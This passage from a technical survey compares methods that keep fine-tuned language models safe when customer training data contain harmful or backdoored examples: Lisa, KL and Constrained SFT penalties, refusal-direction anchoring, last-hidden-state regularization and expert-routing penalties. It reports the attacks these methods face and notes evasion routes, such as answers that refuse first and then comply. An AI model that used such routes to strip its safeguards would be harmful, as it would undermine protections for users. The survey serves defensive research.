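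The full matrix is too large to use, since for 7 billion weights it would have about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The formula above keeps only one number per weight, so it ignores interactions between weights. Das and colleagues report that their method reduced the loss of safety behavior by up to 50% compared with ordinary LoRA, on a single Llama 3 model. The method also splits the update into two parts and penalizes overlap between them, so this figure does not measure the effect of the Fisher weights alone.

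### Lisa

Both kinds of fixed anchor are meant to preserve refusals without showing the model any. Huang and colleagues started instead with the idea of continuing to train on refusals during the customer's job. They alternated between $K_1$ steps on alignment data and $K_2$ steps on customer data, and called this bi-state optimization.

Alternating between alignment data and customer data worked only when the alignment blocks were long, which makes each job more expensive. With 10% harmful data and 1,000 steps per round, the harmful score rose from 37.3 to 48.4 as the alignment block shrank from 900 steps to 100. To find out why, the researchers measured the distance between the weights at the end of consecutive blocks. Both this distance and the alignment loss were lowest with 900 alignment steps. The researchers concluded that the cause was probably "excess drift", meaning that each block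 moved the model too far toward its own data.

That comparison alone cannot establish the cause, because a longer alignment block also gives the model more practice at refusing. Lisa tests the diagnosis more directly by limiting the drift while leaving the number of steps alone. It adds a proximal term to both blocks. Starting from the aligned weights $w_0$, each round $t$ has two parts:

1. Train for $K_1$ steps on alignment data to reduce $L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w - w_t\|^2$. Call the result $\tilde w_{t+1}$.
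2. Train for $K_2$ steps on customer data to reduce $L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w - \tilde w_{t+1}\|^2$. Call the result $w_{t+1}$.

Lisa's anchor is the set of weights at the end of the previous block, which is the aligned model only in the first block. Lisa doesn't directly limit the total distance from $w_0$, so the model can move far away over many rounds, and training on the alignment data has to keep pulling it back.

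By default, Huang and colleagues used 100 alignment steps and 900 customer steps per round, with $\rho = 1$. A job with 5,000 examples, batches of five and 20 epochs takes 20,000 steps, or 20 rounds.

### Three penalties on one weight

An example with a single weight shows how much the choice of anchor matters. Suppose the aligned weight is 0 and the best weight for the customer's task is 10. The safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, the customer's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-10)^2$, and $\rho$ is 4. The sum of the two losses is lowest at $w = 5$.

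With a fixed anchor at 0, the minimum satisfies $(w - 10) + 4w = 0$, so the weight settles at 2.

Suppose the anchor moves to the latest weight after each block, but training uses only customer data. Each block solves $(w - 10) + 4(w - w_t) = 0$, which gives $w_{t+1} = 2 + 0.8\,w_t$. Starting from 0, the weight moves to 2, 3.6, 4.88, and so on, and approaches 10. The penalty slows the customer's training but doesn't change the weight it converges to.

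Lisa inserts an alignment block before each customer block. If every block reaches its exact minimum, the alignment block gives $\tilde w_{t+1} = 0.8\,w_t$ and the customer block gives $w_{t+1} = 2 + 0.8\,\tilde w_{t+1}$.

| Round | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor, customer data only | Lisa, after alignment block | Lisa, after customer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.28 |
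| 3 | 2 | 4.88 | 2.62 | 4.10 |
| Eventually | 2 | 10 | 4.44 | 5.56 |

Lisa eventually alternates between 4.44 and 5.56, on either side of the joint optimum. The published algorithm finishes with a customer block, so the provider would deploy 5.56. Stopping after an alignment block would give 4.44, which is safer.

The example also shows why the term helps when alignment blocks are short. Without it, and with very small gradient steps, a 100/900 split would settle near 9, because the customer's data get nine times as many steps. With the term, each block has a nearby minimum to stop at, so extra customer steps make less difference. Raising $\rho$ narrows the final swing but slows the weight's progress. At $\rho = 100$, the swing eventually stays within 0.03 of 5, but after 20 rounds the weight has only reached about 1.65. In a job of fixed length, a large $\rho$ therefore keeps the model near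 its starting point even though the anchor moves.

### The convergence condition

Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa settles down if $\rho$ is greater than $L$, the smoothness constant. This constant limits how quickly the gradients of the two losses can change:

$$\|\nabla L(w) - \nabla L(w')\| \le L\,\|w - w'\|.$$

On the left, $\nabla L$ stands for the gradient of either loss. The proof also assumes that each block solves its problem exactly, that some subsequence of the weights converges, and that the combined loss satisfies a technical condition on its shape near flat points (the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property). Under these assumptions,

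$$\|\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde w_T) + \nabla L_{\text{cust}}(w_T)\| \to 0$$

as the number of rounds $T$ grows. The two gradients are taken at different points, the ends of the two blocks. In the one-weight example they are 4.44 and −4.44, so the sum is zero even though neither point is the joint optimum.

Huang and colleagues say a large enough $\rho$ is necessary to guarantee convergence, but their theorem shows only that it is sufficient. In the example, $L$ is 1, yet Lisa still settles into a cycle between 2.5 and 7.5 with $\rho = 0.5$. For a language model, $L$ is hard to measure and 100 steps will not solve a block exactly, so a provider has to choose $\rho$ by experiment.

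### Lisa's results

Huang and colleagues varied the split between alignment and customer steps, with and without the proximal term. They used Llama-2-7B on the SST2 task with a poison ratio of 10%.

| Alignment/customer steps | Harmful score without the term | Harmful score with the term | Accuracy with the term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000/0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.56 |
| 900/100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.61 |
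| 700/300 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 94.50 |
| 500/500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.38 |
| 300/700 | 46.4 | 39.6 | 94.72 |
| 100/900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.07 |
| 0/1000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.01 |

Without the distance penalty, the harmful score rose from 34.0 to 51.6 as the alignment steps fell from 1,000 to none. The run that scored 34.0 used no customer data, so it is not a realistic option for a provider. With the penalty, the score rose much more slowly across the mixed splits.

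Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that the term cuts the harmful score by up to 6.54 points and lowers accuracy by up to 0.43 points. These figures are actually differences between averages over five poison ratios, from 0 to 30%. The largest single reduction in harmful score was 9.4 points, at a ratio of 5%, and the largest loss of accuracy was 1.14 points, at 30%. The term made no useful difference on clean data.

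With 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the harmful score was 51.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.2 after Lisa. The aligned model scored 33.9 before any customer training, so Lisa prevented roughly two-thirds of the increase. Mixing 1,000 alignment examples into the customer's file was less effective, giving a score of 43.9. Lisa took 8.3% longer than ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps.

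Lisa reduced accuracy more on harder tasks than on SST2, which is easy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8 but also cut its accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. Accuracy fell from 6.6% to 2.4% on the smaller OPT-2.7B, but rose from 24.3% to 28.0% on Mistral-7B.

The last row of the table, with no alignment steps, is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. A moving anchor should let the model drift toward the customer's optimum, as in the one-weight example, but this row has the lowest harmful score. Huang and colleagues explain that the term holds the weights near their starting point, which is what a fixed anchor would do. The code may never have updated the anchor when there was no second block to switch to.

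If so, this run is a much more favorable test of a fixed anchor than the paper's EWC baseline. Averaged over the five poison ratios, the version with only a proximal term had a harmful score of 32.46 and an accuracy of 87.02%, the EWC baseline had 42.94 and 18.23%, and full Lisa had 39.58 and 94.75%. On these figures, the alignment data improved accuracy rather than safety, by letting the model move further from its starting point without losing all of its refusals.

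Lisa also works well with other defenses. Aligning the model with Vaccine first lowered Lisa's average harmful score from 39.58 to 32.86 and reduced accuracy by 0.78 points. Filtering the customer's data first also helped, but Huang and colleagues used the same moderation model as both the filter and the judge, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

### Equal distances with unequal effects

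The main objection to these penalties, as the two-weight model showed, is that distance is a poor measure of damage.

Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from their original values tended to have a higher attack success rate. When they added increasing random noise to a model's weights, refusals disappeared while usefulness was still falling only slowly. A limit on distance should therefore protect refusals before it does much harm to general ability, at least for random changes.

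However, customer training does not move the weights at random. Kim and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another general-instruction dataset, and the ASR was 0, compared with 15.96 for a similar number of Dolly examples. They do not report how far the weights moved in each case, but such a large difference between jobs of similar length suggests that the direction of movement matters as well as the distance.

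Two papers on the geometry of weight changes support the view that direction matters, but they suggest different remedies. *AsFT* reports that moving the weights along the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version preserves safety, while moving at right angles to it quickly destroys safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the safety gradient lies in a few directions, the task gradient spreads over many, and the two often conflict. A broad penalty is reasonable if nearly every direction at right angles to alignment is dangerous. But if safety depends on only a few directions, a broad penalty mostly restricts harmless changes, and the provider would do better to penalize selected directions.

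A uniform penalty also restrains the weights less in directions where the customer's data pull harder. Suppose the customer's loss along one direction is $\tfrac{c}{2}(w-10)^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. A fixed anchor at 0 then leaves the weight at $10c/(c+\rho)$. With $\rho = 4$, the weight stops at 2 if $c$ is 1 but reaches 9 if $c$ is 36. Harmful examples may well pull hard, since an aligned model gives their answers very low probability. This could explain why Huang and colleagues' fixed-anchor baseline lost safety while learning almost nothing about the task.

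With LoRA, a penalty on the trainable weights can increase even when the model doesn't change. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ moves both matrices but leaves the update $BA$ unchanged. Penalizing the size of $BA$ avoids this.

### Lisa in later comparisons

Later comparisons with Lisa mostly come from researchers proposing a competing method, who have less reason to tune Lisa carefully. In the Booster experiments described above, Lisa did worse than Booster on small customer files and about the same on the largest. Experiments on SAP, a sharpness-aware method covered later, also use Lisa as a baseline.

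Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) ran a harsher test in *Learning to Stay Safe*. They trained five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs, with no harmless data mixed in. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the ASR to between 96 and 97. Lisa kept it between 63 and 69, which was better than Vaccine (86 to 89) but slightly worse than Antidote (59 to 64), a method that repairs the model after training.

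The short job may have put Lisa at a disadvantage. With Lisa's default batch size of five, 300 examples for 20 epochs come to 1,200 steps, little more than one round of 100 alignment steps and 900 customer steps. The result could depend heavily on the block lengths that Goel and colleagues chose. Constrained SFT had a far lower ASR in the same test, between 4 and 14. It also keeps the model near a fixed anchor, but it penalizes changes in output probabilities, mainly for the first few tokens of an answer, rather than changes in the weights.

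## Penalizing changes in outputs and internal activations

The two-weight example showed that a limit on weight distance can allow harmful changes, and the same thing happens in real language models. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to the aligned ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance from the aligned weights barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on a harmless task moved the weights farther, by more than 2.

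Models with quite different weights can give nearly the same answers, so instead of constraining the weights, a provider can constrain the probabilities the model gives to possible answers or the activations that lead to them.

### The KL penalty

Write $p_0$ for the aligned model's next-token probabilities at some position in an answer and $p$ for those of the model in training. The KL divergence between them is

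$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The provider averages it over the positions in the answers and adds it to the customer's loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$.

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure." In reply to a harmful request, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and after customer training both are 0.5. The divergence is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 1.61. Papers use both versions, and Goel and colleagues use one in their main formula and the other in their description of the code, so a provider that copies a penalty strength should check which version it was used with.

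If the target token in the customer's file is "Sure," the customer's loss alone pushes that token's probability toward 1. With the first version of the penalty added, the total loss is lowest when the probability is $(1 + 0.01\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.505 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.109 for $\lambda = 9$. The arithmetic is the same if the unlikely token is legitimate, such as a product code that was not in the aligned model's training data. A KL penalty works against raising the probability of any token that is unlikely under the aligned model, whether or not the token is harmful.

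The simplest version compares the models on the customer's own examples, so it needs no other data. If those examples are harmless, though, the comparison includes no harmful requests and protects refusals only indirectly. The provider can instead compare the models on alignment data. SafeGrad, a gradient-correction method covered later, uses a KL divergence in its safety loss.

The penalty also requires the aligned model's probabilities, so the provider has to run that model as a reference. Goel and colleagues found that keeping a second copy in memory roughly doubles peak memory use. LoRA makes the second copy unnecessary, because the provider can switch off the LoRA update and run the same model once more, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) do in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. This adds computation but very little memory.

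Goel and colleagues also tried computing the reference outputs once, before training, and storing them. For 300 examples of 2,048 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000, they put the storage at about 74 gigabytes. Storage grows in proportion to the number of examples, so 5,000 examples would need about 1.2 terabytes.

### Protecting the first tokens of an answer

A uniform KL penalty weights every token position in an answer equally. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot," its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning seems to exploit the same dependence. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success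 rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the output probabilities changed most at the start of the answer.

Their method, Constrained SFT (for supervised fine-tuning), is the one that beat Lisa in Goel and colleagues' test. It replaces the customer's cross-entropy loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p(a_t)}{p_0(a_t)}\right).$$

Here $a_t$ is the wanted token at position $t$, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at that position. The gradient shows more clearly what the formula does. It equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient for each token times

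$$\frac{2}{1 + \left(p(a_t)/p_0(a_t)\right)^{\beta_t}}.$$

This multiplier is 1 at the start of training, when $p = p_0$, and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was under the aligned model. Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

| Position in the answer | $\beta$ | Multiplier after a 10-fold rise in probability | After a 100-fold rise |
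|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Tokens 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

A harmful opening starts with a tiny probability that has to increase many times over, and the multiplier nearly stops that increase. If the aligned model already gives a token a probability of 0.5, that probability can at most double, so the token's multiplier never falls below 0.4. This is probably why many ordinary tasks suffer little.

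Qi and colleagues tested the method on three attacks and three harmless tasks. They measured the attack success rate on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, and scored summaries and database queries by their overlap with reference answers.

| Customer data | Llama-2-7B-Chat ASR, ordinary → constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT ASR, ordinary → constrained | Llama task score | Gemma task score |
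|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 → 4.6 | 81.6 → 1.9 | – | – |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 79.5 → 8.1 | 83.6 → 9.1 | – | – |
| Backdoor, tested with the trigger | 90.9 → 10.9 | 82.3 → 1.9 | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4 → 3.2 | 2.0 → 2.4 | 51.7 → 50.1 | 51.5 → 51.9 |
| Database queries | 15.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 2.4 | 99.1 → 98.5 | 99.2 → 98.6 |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 3.3 → 2.0 | 2.9 → 1.7 | 41.7 → 37.4 | 63.3 → 63.6 |

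The constraint reduced task performance most on math with Llama. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, and the constraint reduced that gain by about a quarter. On Gemma, the harmless tasks hardly affected safety even without the constraint, so those results provide little evidence about the method.

Constrained SFT needs no alignment data. From the reference model, it uses only the probability assigned to the target token at each position. A provider could store these probabilities for the 300 examples above in about 2.5 megabytes, which would avoid the doubled memory use that Goel and colleagues measured.

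The method has two weaknesses. First, the multiplier is always positive, so the constraint slows a harmful change but never reverses it, whereas a KL penalty pulls the probabilities back. Long fine-tuning jobs can therefore do more damage. Second, later tokens are almost unconstrained. If harmful examples opened with a refusal and then complied, the first five tokens would already be probable, and the constraint would do little to stop the model from learning the rest.

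The aligned model often continues a harmful answer once it has been started. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time. More safety training on 256 examples cut this to 2.8%. Half the time, this training placed the refusal after the start of a harmful answer. A provider could use this defense at the alignment stage and combine it with Constrained SFT. On its own, it reduced the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data but left the model vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

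### Letting a risk score set the penalty

Goel and colleagues keep the KL penalty over the whole answer but vary its strength during training. They minimize

$$(1-b_t)\,L_{\text{cust}} + b_t\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad b_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is a risk score between 0 and 1 for the current batch. At a score of 0, the customer's loss has nine times the weight of the KL term, and at a score of 1 the ratio reverses. In the two-token example, "Sure" would settle at a probability of 0.901 in the first case and 0.109 in the second.

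The risk score can come from a judge or a simple classifier. The judge, a separate language model (gpt-oss-20b), grades generated answers from 1 to 5, and the provider rescales the grade. The classifier uses the aligned model's activations at the last token of the prompt to estimate whether the request is harmful. It needs labeled harmful and harmless instructions, which Goel and colleagues took mainly from a collection of 11,332 examples they built. The judge added 17.5% to training time, while the classifier added no measurable time. After harmful training, the two versions gave ASRs within 0.3 points of each other on all five models.

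In the test with 300 harmful examples described earlier, adaptive regularization ended with an ASR between 1.7 and 9.1, compared with 4 to 14 for Constrained SFT. A fixed KL weight of 0.9 did about as well as the adaptive version on the two models tested, with an ASR of 9.3 on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7 on Llama-3.2-3B. This is expected from the formula, because the score should stay near 1 on an entirely harmful file. Adaptation should help most when harmful and harmless examples are mixed.

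On Alpaca with 1% to 9% harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 1 and 9, compared with 63 to 95 for ordinary training. But Constrained SFT, which has no risk score, kept the ASR between 3 and 12 and produced answers of similar quality. The math results are even less informative about usefulness, because ordinary training on GSM8K lowered accuracy on four of the five models, from 86.7% to 65.8% in the worst case. Those training settings were a poor choice for a customer who wanted better math.

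If a risk score is too high, the full penalty applies to legitimate data, which could easily happen to a security company that trains a model to explain malware. If the score is too low, the model trains on harmful examples with the lowest penalty.

The "obedient agent" attack is a good test of how the method performs when the classifier's score is low, because the attack's requests are innocuous and the classifier scores only the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training on such examples raised the ASR from 3.4 to 22.8, and training with adaptive regularization still raised it to 16.0. Training on harmless math data had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-3B, where the ASR was 13.3 with the method and 14.0 without it. The Llama models did much better on the math test, so even the minimum penalty may be enough for some models.

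Goel and colleagues give a theoretical bound under which performance loss grows at most in proportion to the risk score's average error, but that average can be small even when the classifier misses every harmful example. If 1% of a file is harmful and the classifier scores every harmful example 0 instead of 1, with no other mistakes, the average error is only 0.01. The model still trains on all the harmful examples with the weakest penalty, and a handful can be enough to weaken refusals. Averaging scores over a batch can also leave harmful examples with a weak penalty, even when the classifier is right, because one harmful example among seven harmless ones would raise the score only to 0.125 and the KL weight only to 0.2.

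### Holding the refusal direction in place

Goel and colleagues use activations only to measure risk, but a provider can also penalize changes in them. Most changes have nothing to do with refusals, so *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) constrains a single direction at each layer instead of taking the direct approach of penalizing any change.

Du and colleagues find the refusal direction by averaging a layer's activations at the last token of each instruction in a harmful set, subtracting the same average for harmless instructions, and scaling the result to length 1. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse, and that removing the activations' component along it makes the model comply. Du and colleagues measured the direction again during customer training and found that it turned away from its original position,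 fastest in the first epoch.

Their method, ProCon, measures how far each activation extends along the original direction and penalizes changes in that number. For an activation $x_{\ell,j}$ at layer $\ell$ and answer position $j$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cust}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell,j} \left| r_\ell^\top x_{\ell,j}(w) - r_\ell^\top x_{\ell,j}(w_0) \right|,$$

where $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction. If an activation had two components and refusals depended on the first, moving it from (3, 4) to (3, 10) would cost nothing, while moving it to (1, 4) would add 2 to the sum.

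A penalty strength of 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training helped without harming the task, but higher values made the model learn less. Du and colleagues therefore also tried a strength of 1 or 2 in the early epochs and no penalty afterward. They then added 1,000 safety examples, because ordinary customer data contain few prompts on the harmful side of the refusal direction. They trained on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, and counted any answer without a listed safe phrase as a successful attack.

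| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Mild constraint throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong constraint early, then none | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Strong constraint early, plus safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. The safety examples account for part of the reduction in ASR in the last row. On Llama-2, they cut the ASR to 35.3 without any constraint, and adding the constraint lowered it further to 12.9. When Du and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to the Llama-2 data, the full method kept the ASR at 15.2, compared with 67.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

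The early constraint makes training longer, and the number of epochs it needs varies between models. It also leaves the rest of the fine-tuning job unprotected. The tested jobs ran for ten epochs of ordinary training, and a longer job with more harmful data would be a harder test.

### Redundancy and the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues doubt that any constraint inside the model can stay effective for long. A network with billions of weights has many ways to produce the same harmful answer, so training can satisfy the constraint and still teach the model to give that answer. In addition to the weight-distance test described above, they trained the model on harmful data while limiting how far its internal activations could move. Between steps 120 and 480, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59, though the distance the activations had moved stayed nearly constant and well below the distance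 in harmless training.

In a third test, they restricted training to rank-1 LoRA updates, freezing $A$ at random values and training only $B$. The model became harmful every time. They conclude that harmful directions are common throughout weight space. The result fits that conclusion, but the restriction is milder than it sounds, because $B$ still has one trainable number for every row of each weight matrix.

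Changes to the model's layers can affect its output only through the last hidden state, the activation after the final layer. To score a possible next token $v$, the model multiplies this state $h$ by a fixed vector $u_v$ for that token. If the state moves by $\Delta h$, the score can change by at most $\|\Delta h\|\,\|u_v\|$. Keeping the state close to its original value therefore keeps the next-token probabilities close to theirs, however much the earlier layers have changed.

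Lu and colleagues' method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), does this for a small set of harmful prompts $x_1,\dots,x_K$. The provider records the aligned model's last hidden state $h_0(x_i)$ at the end of each prompt, then minimizes

$$L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left\|h(x_i; w) - h_0(x_i)\right\|^2.$$

The method needs no written refusals, and it needs the customer's file only for ordinary training. Lu and colleagues used eight prompts drawn at random from BeaverTails and set $\lambda$ to 50, which made training take 7% longer.

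They trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on files that were 10% harmful, using four different tasks. These are averages over the four, with BeaverTails' moderation model as the judge:

| Method | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| Constrained SFT | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2 |

On SST2, the sentence-labeling task, the harmful score stayed below 10 even when the poison ratio reached 30%. When the data contained a backdoor, SBR's harmful score on triggered requests was 4.7, against 65.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. The harmful score depended heavily on the layer where the provider applied the penalty. It was 76.8 at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30, and 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer.

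This supports the argument about redundancy, at least for a constraint on one layer. It does not show that ProCon would fail, because ProCon constrains all layers at once. The comparison with Lisa is also weak. A file of 1,000 examples in batches of 32 gives about 640 steps, fewer than the 1,000 in one of Lisa's default rounds, so Lisa probably returned to its alignment data rarely or never after the first block.

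A single harmful prompt was enough to reduce the score on SST2 from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues found that the aligned model's last hidden states for different harmful requests lie close together, at an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the chosen prompt, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests. Holding one state in place would therefore tend to hold nearby states too. This depends on how the aligned model represents harmful requests, and requests outside the cluster might get much less protection.

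The last hidden state at the end of a prompt also determines only the first token of the answer. SBR may influence later tokens, because the same weights produce them, but its penalty does not measure them. Data in which the answer begins with a refusal and then complies could, in principle, get around both SBR and Constrained SFT. The argument also assumes that training does not change the token vectors $u_v$. A provider that also trains them would have to constrain them separately.

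### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models divide parts of their layers into many smaller networks, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token and weights their outputs. Customer fine-tuning can weaken refusals by sending harmful requests to different experts, even if the experts that normally produce refusals stay the same.

SafeMoE addresses this by penalizing changes in routing on harmful prompts. With $g_\ell(x)$ for the weights that the router at layer $\ell$ gives to the experts, its objective has the general form

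$$L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \lambda \sum_{x,\ell} D\!\left(g_\ell(x; w),\, g_\ell(x; w_0)\right),$$

where $D$ measures the gap between the two sets of routing weights. If the aligned router gives two experts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and customer training changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty pushes them back toward the original values. The provider needs a set of harmful prompts and the aligned model's routing weights for them, which take far less space than a full set of output probabilities.

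Lu and colleagues' objection also applies to a routing penalty. An expert that once produced refusals can learn to comply while the router keeps sending it the same requests. The penalty therefore makes most sense alongside a limit on changes to the experts or the outputs.

### Preventing emergent misalignment

The methods so far mainly aim to preserve refusals. Customer training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow kind of bad behavior in the data spreads to unrelated subjects. In one case, a model trained to write insecure code suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions.

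Kaczér and colleagues tested ways for a provider to prevent broad misbehavior during training. They used four datasets of bad answers, on code, law, medicine and security. They judged each intervention by whether it prevented the broad misbehavior, let the model learn the narrow behavior in the data, allowed normal learning on harmless tasks and kept answers coherent. The second criterion matters because a customer can have a legitimate reason to train a narrow behavior that the aligned model would avoid, and a provider may want to allow it if it stays narrow.

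The conference abstract by Kaczér and colleagues lists four interventions. Two are penalties, one on KL divergence computed on the customer's data and one on squared changes in activations at every fifth layer. The third, persona-vector steering, adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. The added direction already supplies some of the bad behavior in the data, so the weights need to change less to produce it. The fourth, interleaving, mixes ordinary instruction examples into the customer's data. The full paper adds inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, for much the same reason as steering.

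Their summary covers all of these except the activation penalty, and includes an improved version of interleaving:

| Intervention | Prevents broad misbehavior | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow behavior | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Persona-vector steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
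| Interleaving, random examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interleaving, selected examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The KL penalty did poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. As the two-token example shows, the penalty keeps the probability of an unlikely answer low even when the customer has good reason to want that answer. Steering worked well with ordinary supervised training but could stop the model from learning at all in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own answers. Inoculation prompting prevented broad misbehavior in a model with 32 billion weights but worked less well in one with 7 billion.

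For the improved version of interleaving, the researchers chose examples that a misaligned model finds much harder to predict than the aligned model does. They ranked each example by

$$\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. If the losses are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is about 0.6. If they are 2.3 and 2.0, the gap is the same but the score is only 0.15.

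Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on them made answers to general questions incoherent more often, so the researchers filtered out answers with words like "sorry" near the beginning. A provider would have to train the misaligned models in advance. It would not need to know what the customer plans to upload, because Kaczér and colleagues never trained those models on the dataset they were testing. Each added example also lengthens the customer's training job. Kaczér and colleagues tried mixtures with 1% to 50% added data.

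## Sharpness-aware training on customer data

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes the point at which the training software computes each gradient, so that training favors flat regions, where the loss changes slowly. Unlike the penalties described so far, it does not compare the model in training with the aligned model. Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2021 to make neural networks more accurate on unseen data. A provider could use it for customer jobs in the hope that a model in a flat region keeps more of its refusals.

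### SAM's two steps

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon).$$

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it. For a small $\epsilon$, the loss $L(w+\epsilon)$ is about $L(w) + \epsilon \cdot \nabla L(w)$. This is largest when $\epsilon$ points along the gradient and has the full length $\rho$:

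$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}.$$

Each training step then has two parts. The software moves uphill to $w + \epsilon$ and computes the gradient there. It then goes back to $w$ and uses that gradient for the update:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w + \epsilon).$$

Computing two gradients makes each step take about twice as long.

For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + 100y^2)$ has gradient $(x, 100y)$. At the point (1, 0.1), the gradient is (1, 10), with a length of about 10.05. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the uphill move is about (0.005, 0.050) and leads to (1.005, 0.150), where the gradient is about (1.005, 14.98). SAM therefore uses a gradient that is about half again as large along $y$, the direction in which the loss curves sharply, but almost unchanged along $x$.

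The extra push keeps the weights from settling in a narrow valley. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step takes $y$ from 0.1 to 0, the bottom of the valley. The SAM step overshoots to about −0.05, and later steps keep $y$ jumping between roughly −0.05 and 0.05. In a model with many possible minima, these jumps can carry the weights toward a wider valley. SAM's objective also penalizes narrow minima. At the bottom of this valley, the highest loss within a distance of 0.05 is 0.125. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, that loss would be 0.00125.

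SAM's measure of sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. In a LoRA update, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged but alters the effect of a disturbance of fixed length. Kwon and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021 with adaptive SAM (ASAM), which measures the disturbance relative to the size of each weight:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{w^2 \odot \nabla L(w)}{\|w \odot \nabla L(w)\|},$$

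where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, ASAM changes both coordinates by about 3.5%, and the gradient becomes about (1.035, 10.35). The same radius therefore means different things in the two methods. If every weight is about 0.02 in size, ASAM moves the weights only one-fiftieth as far as SAM does with the same $\rho$.

### Which loss becomes flatter

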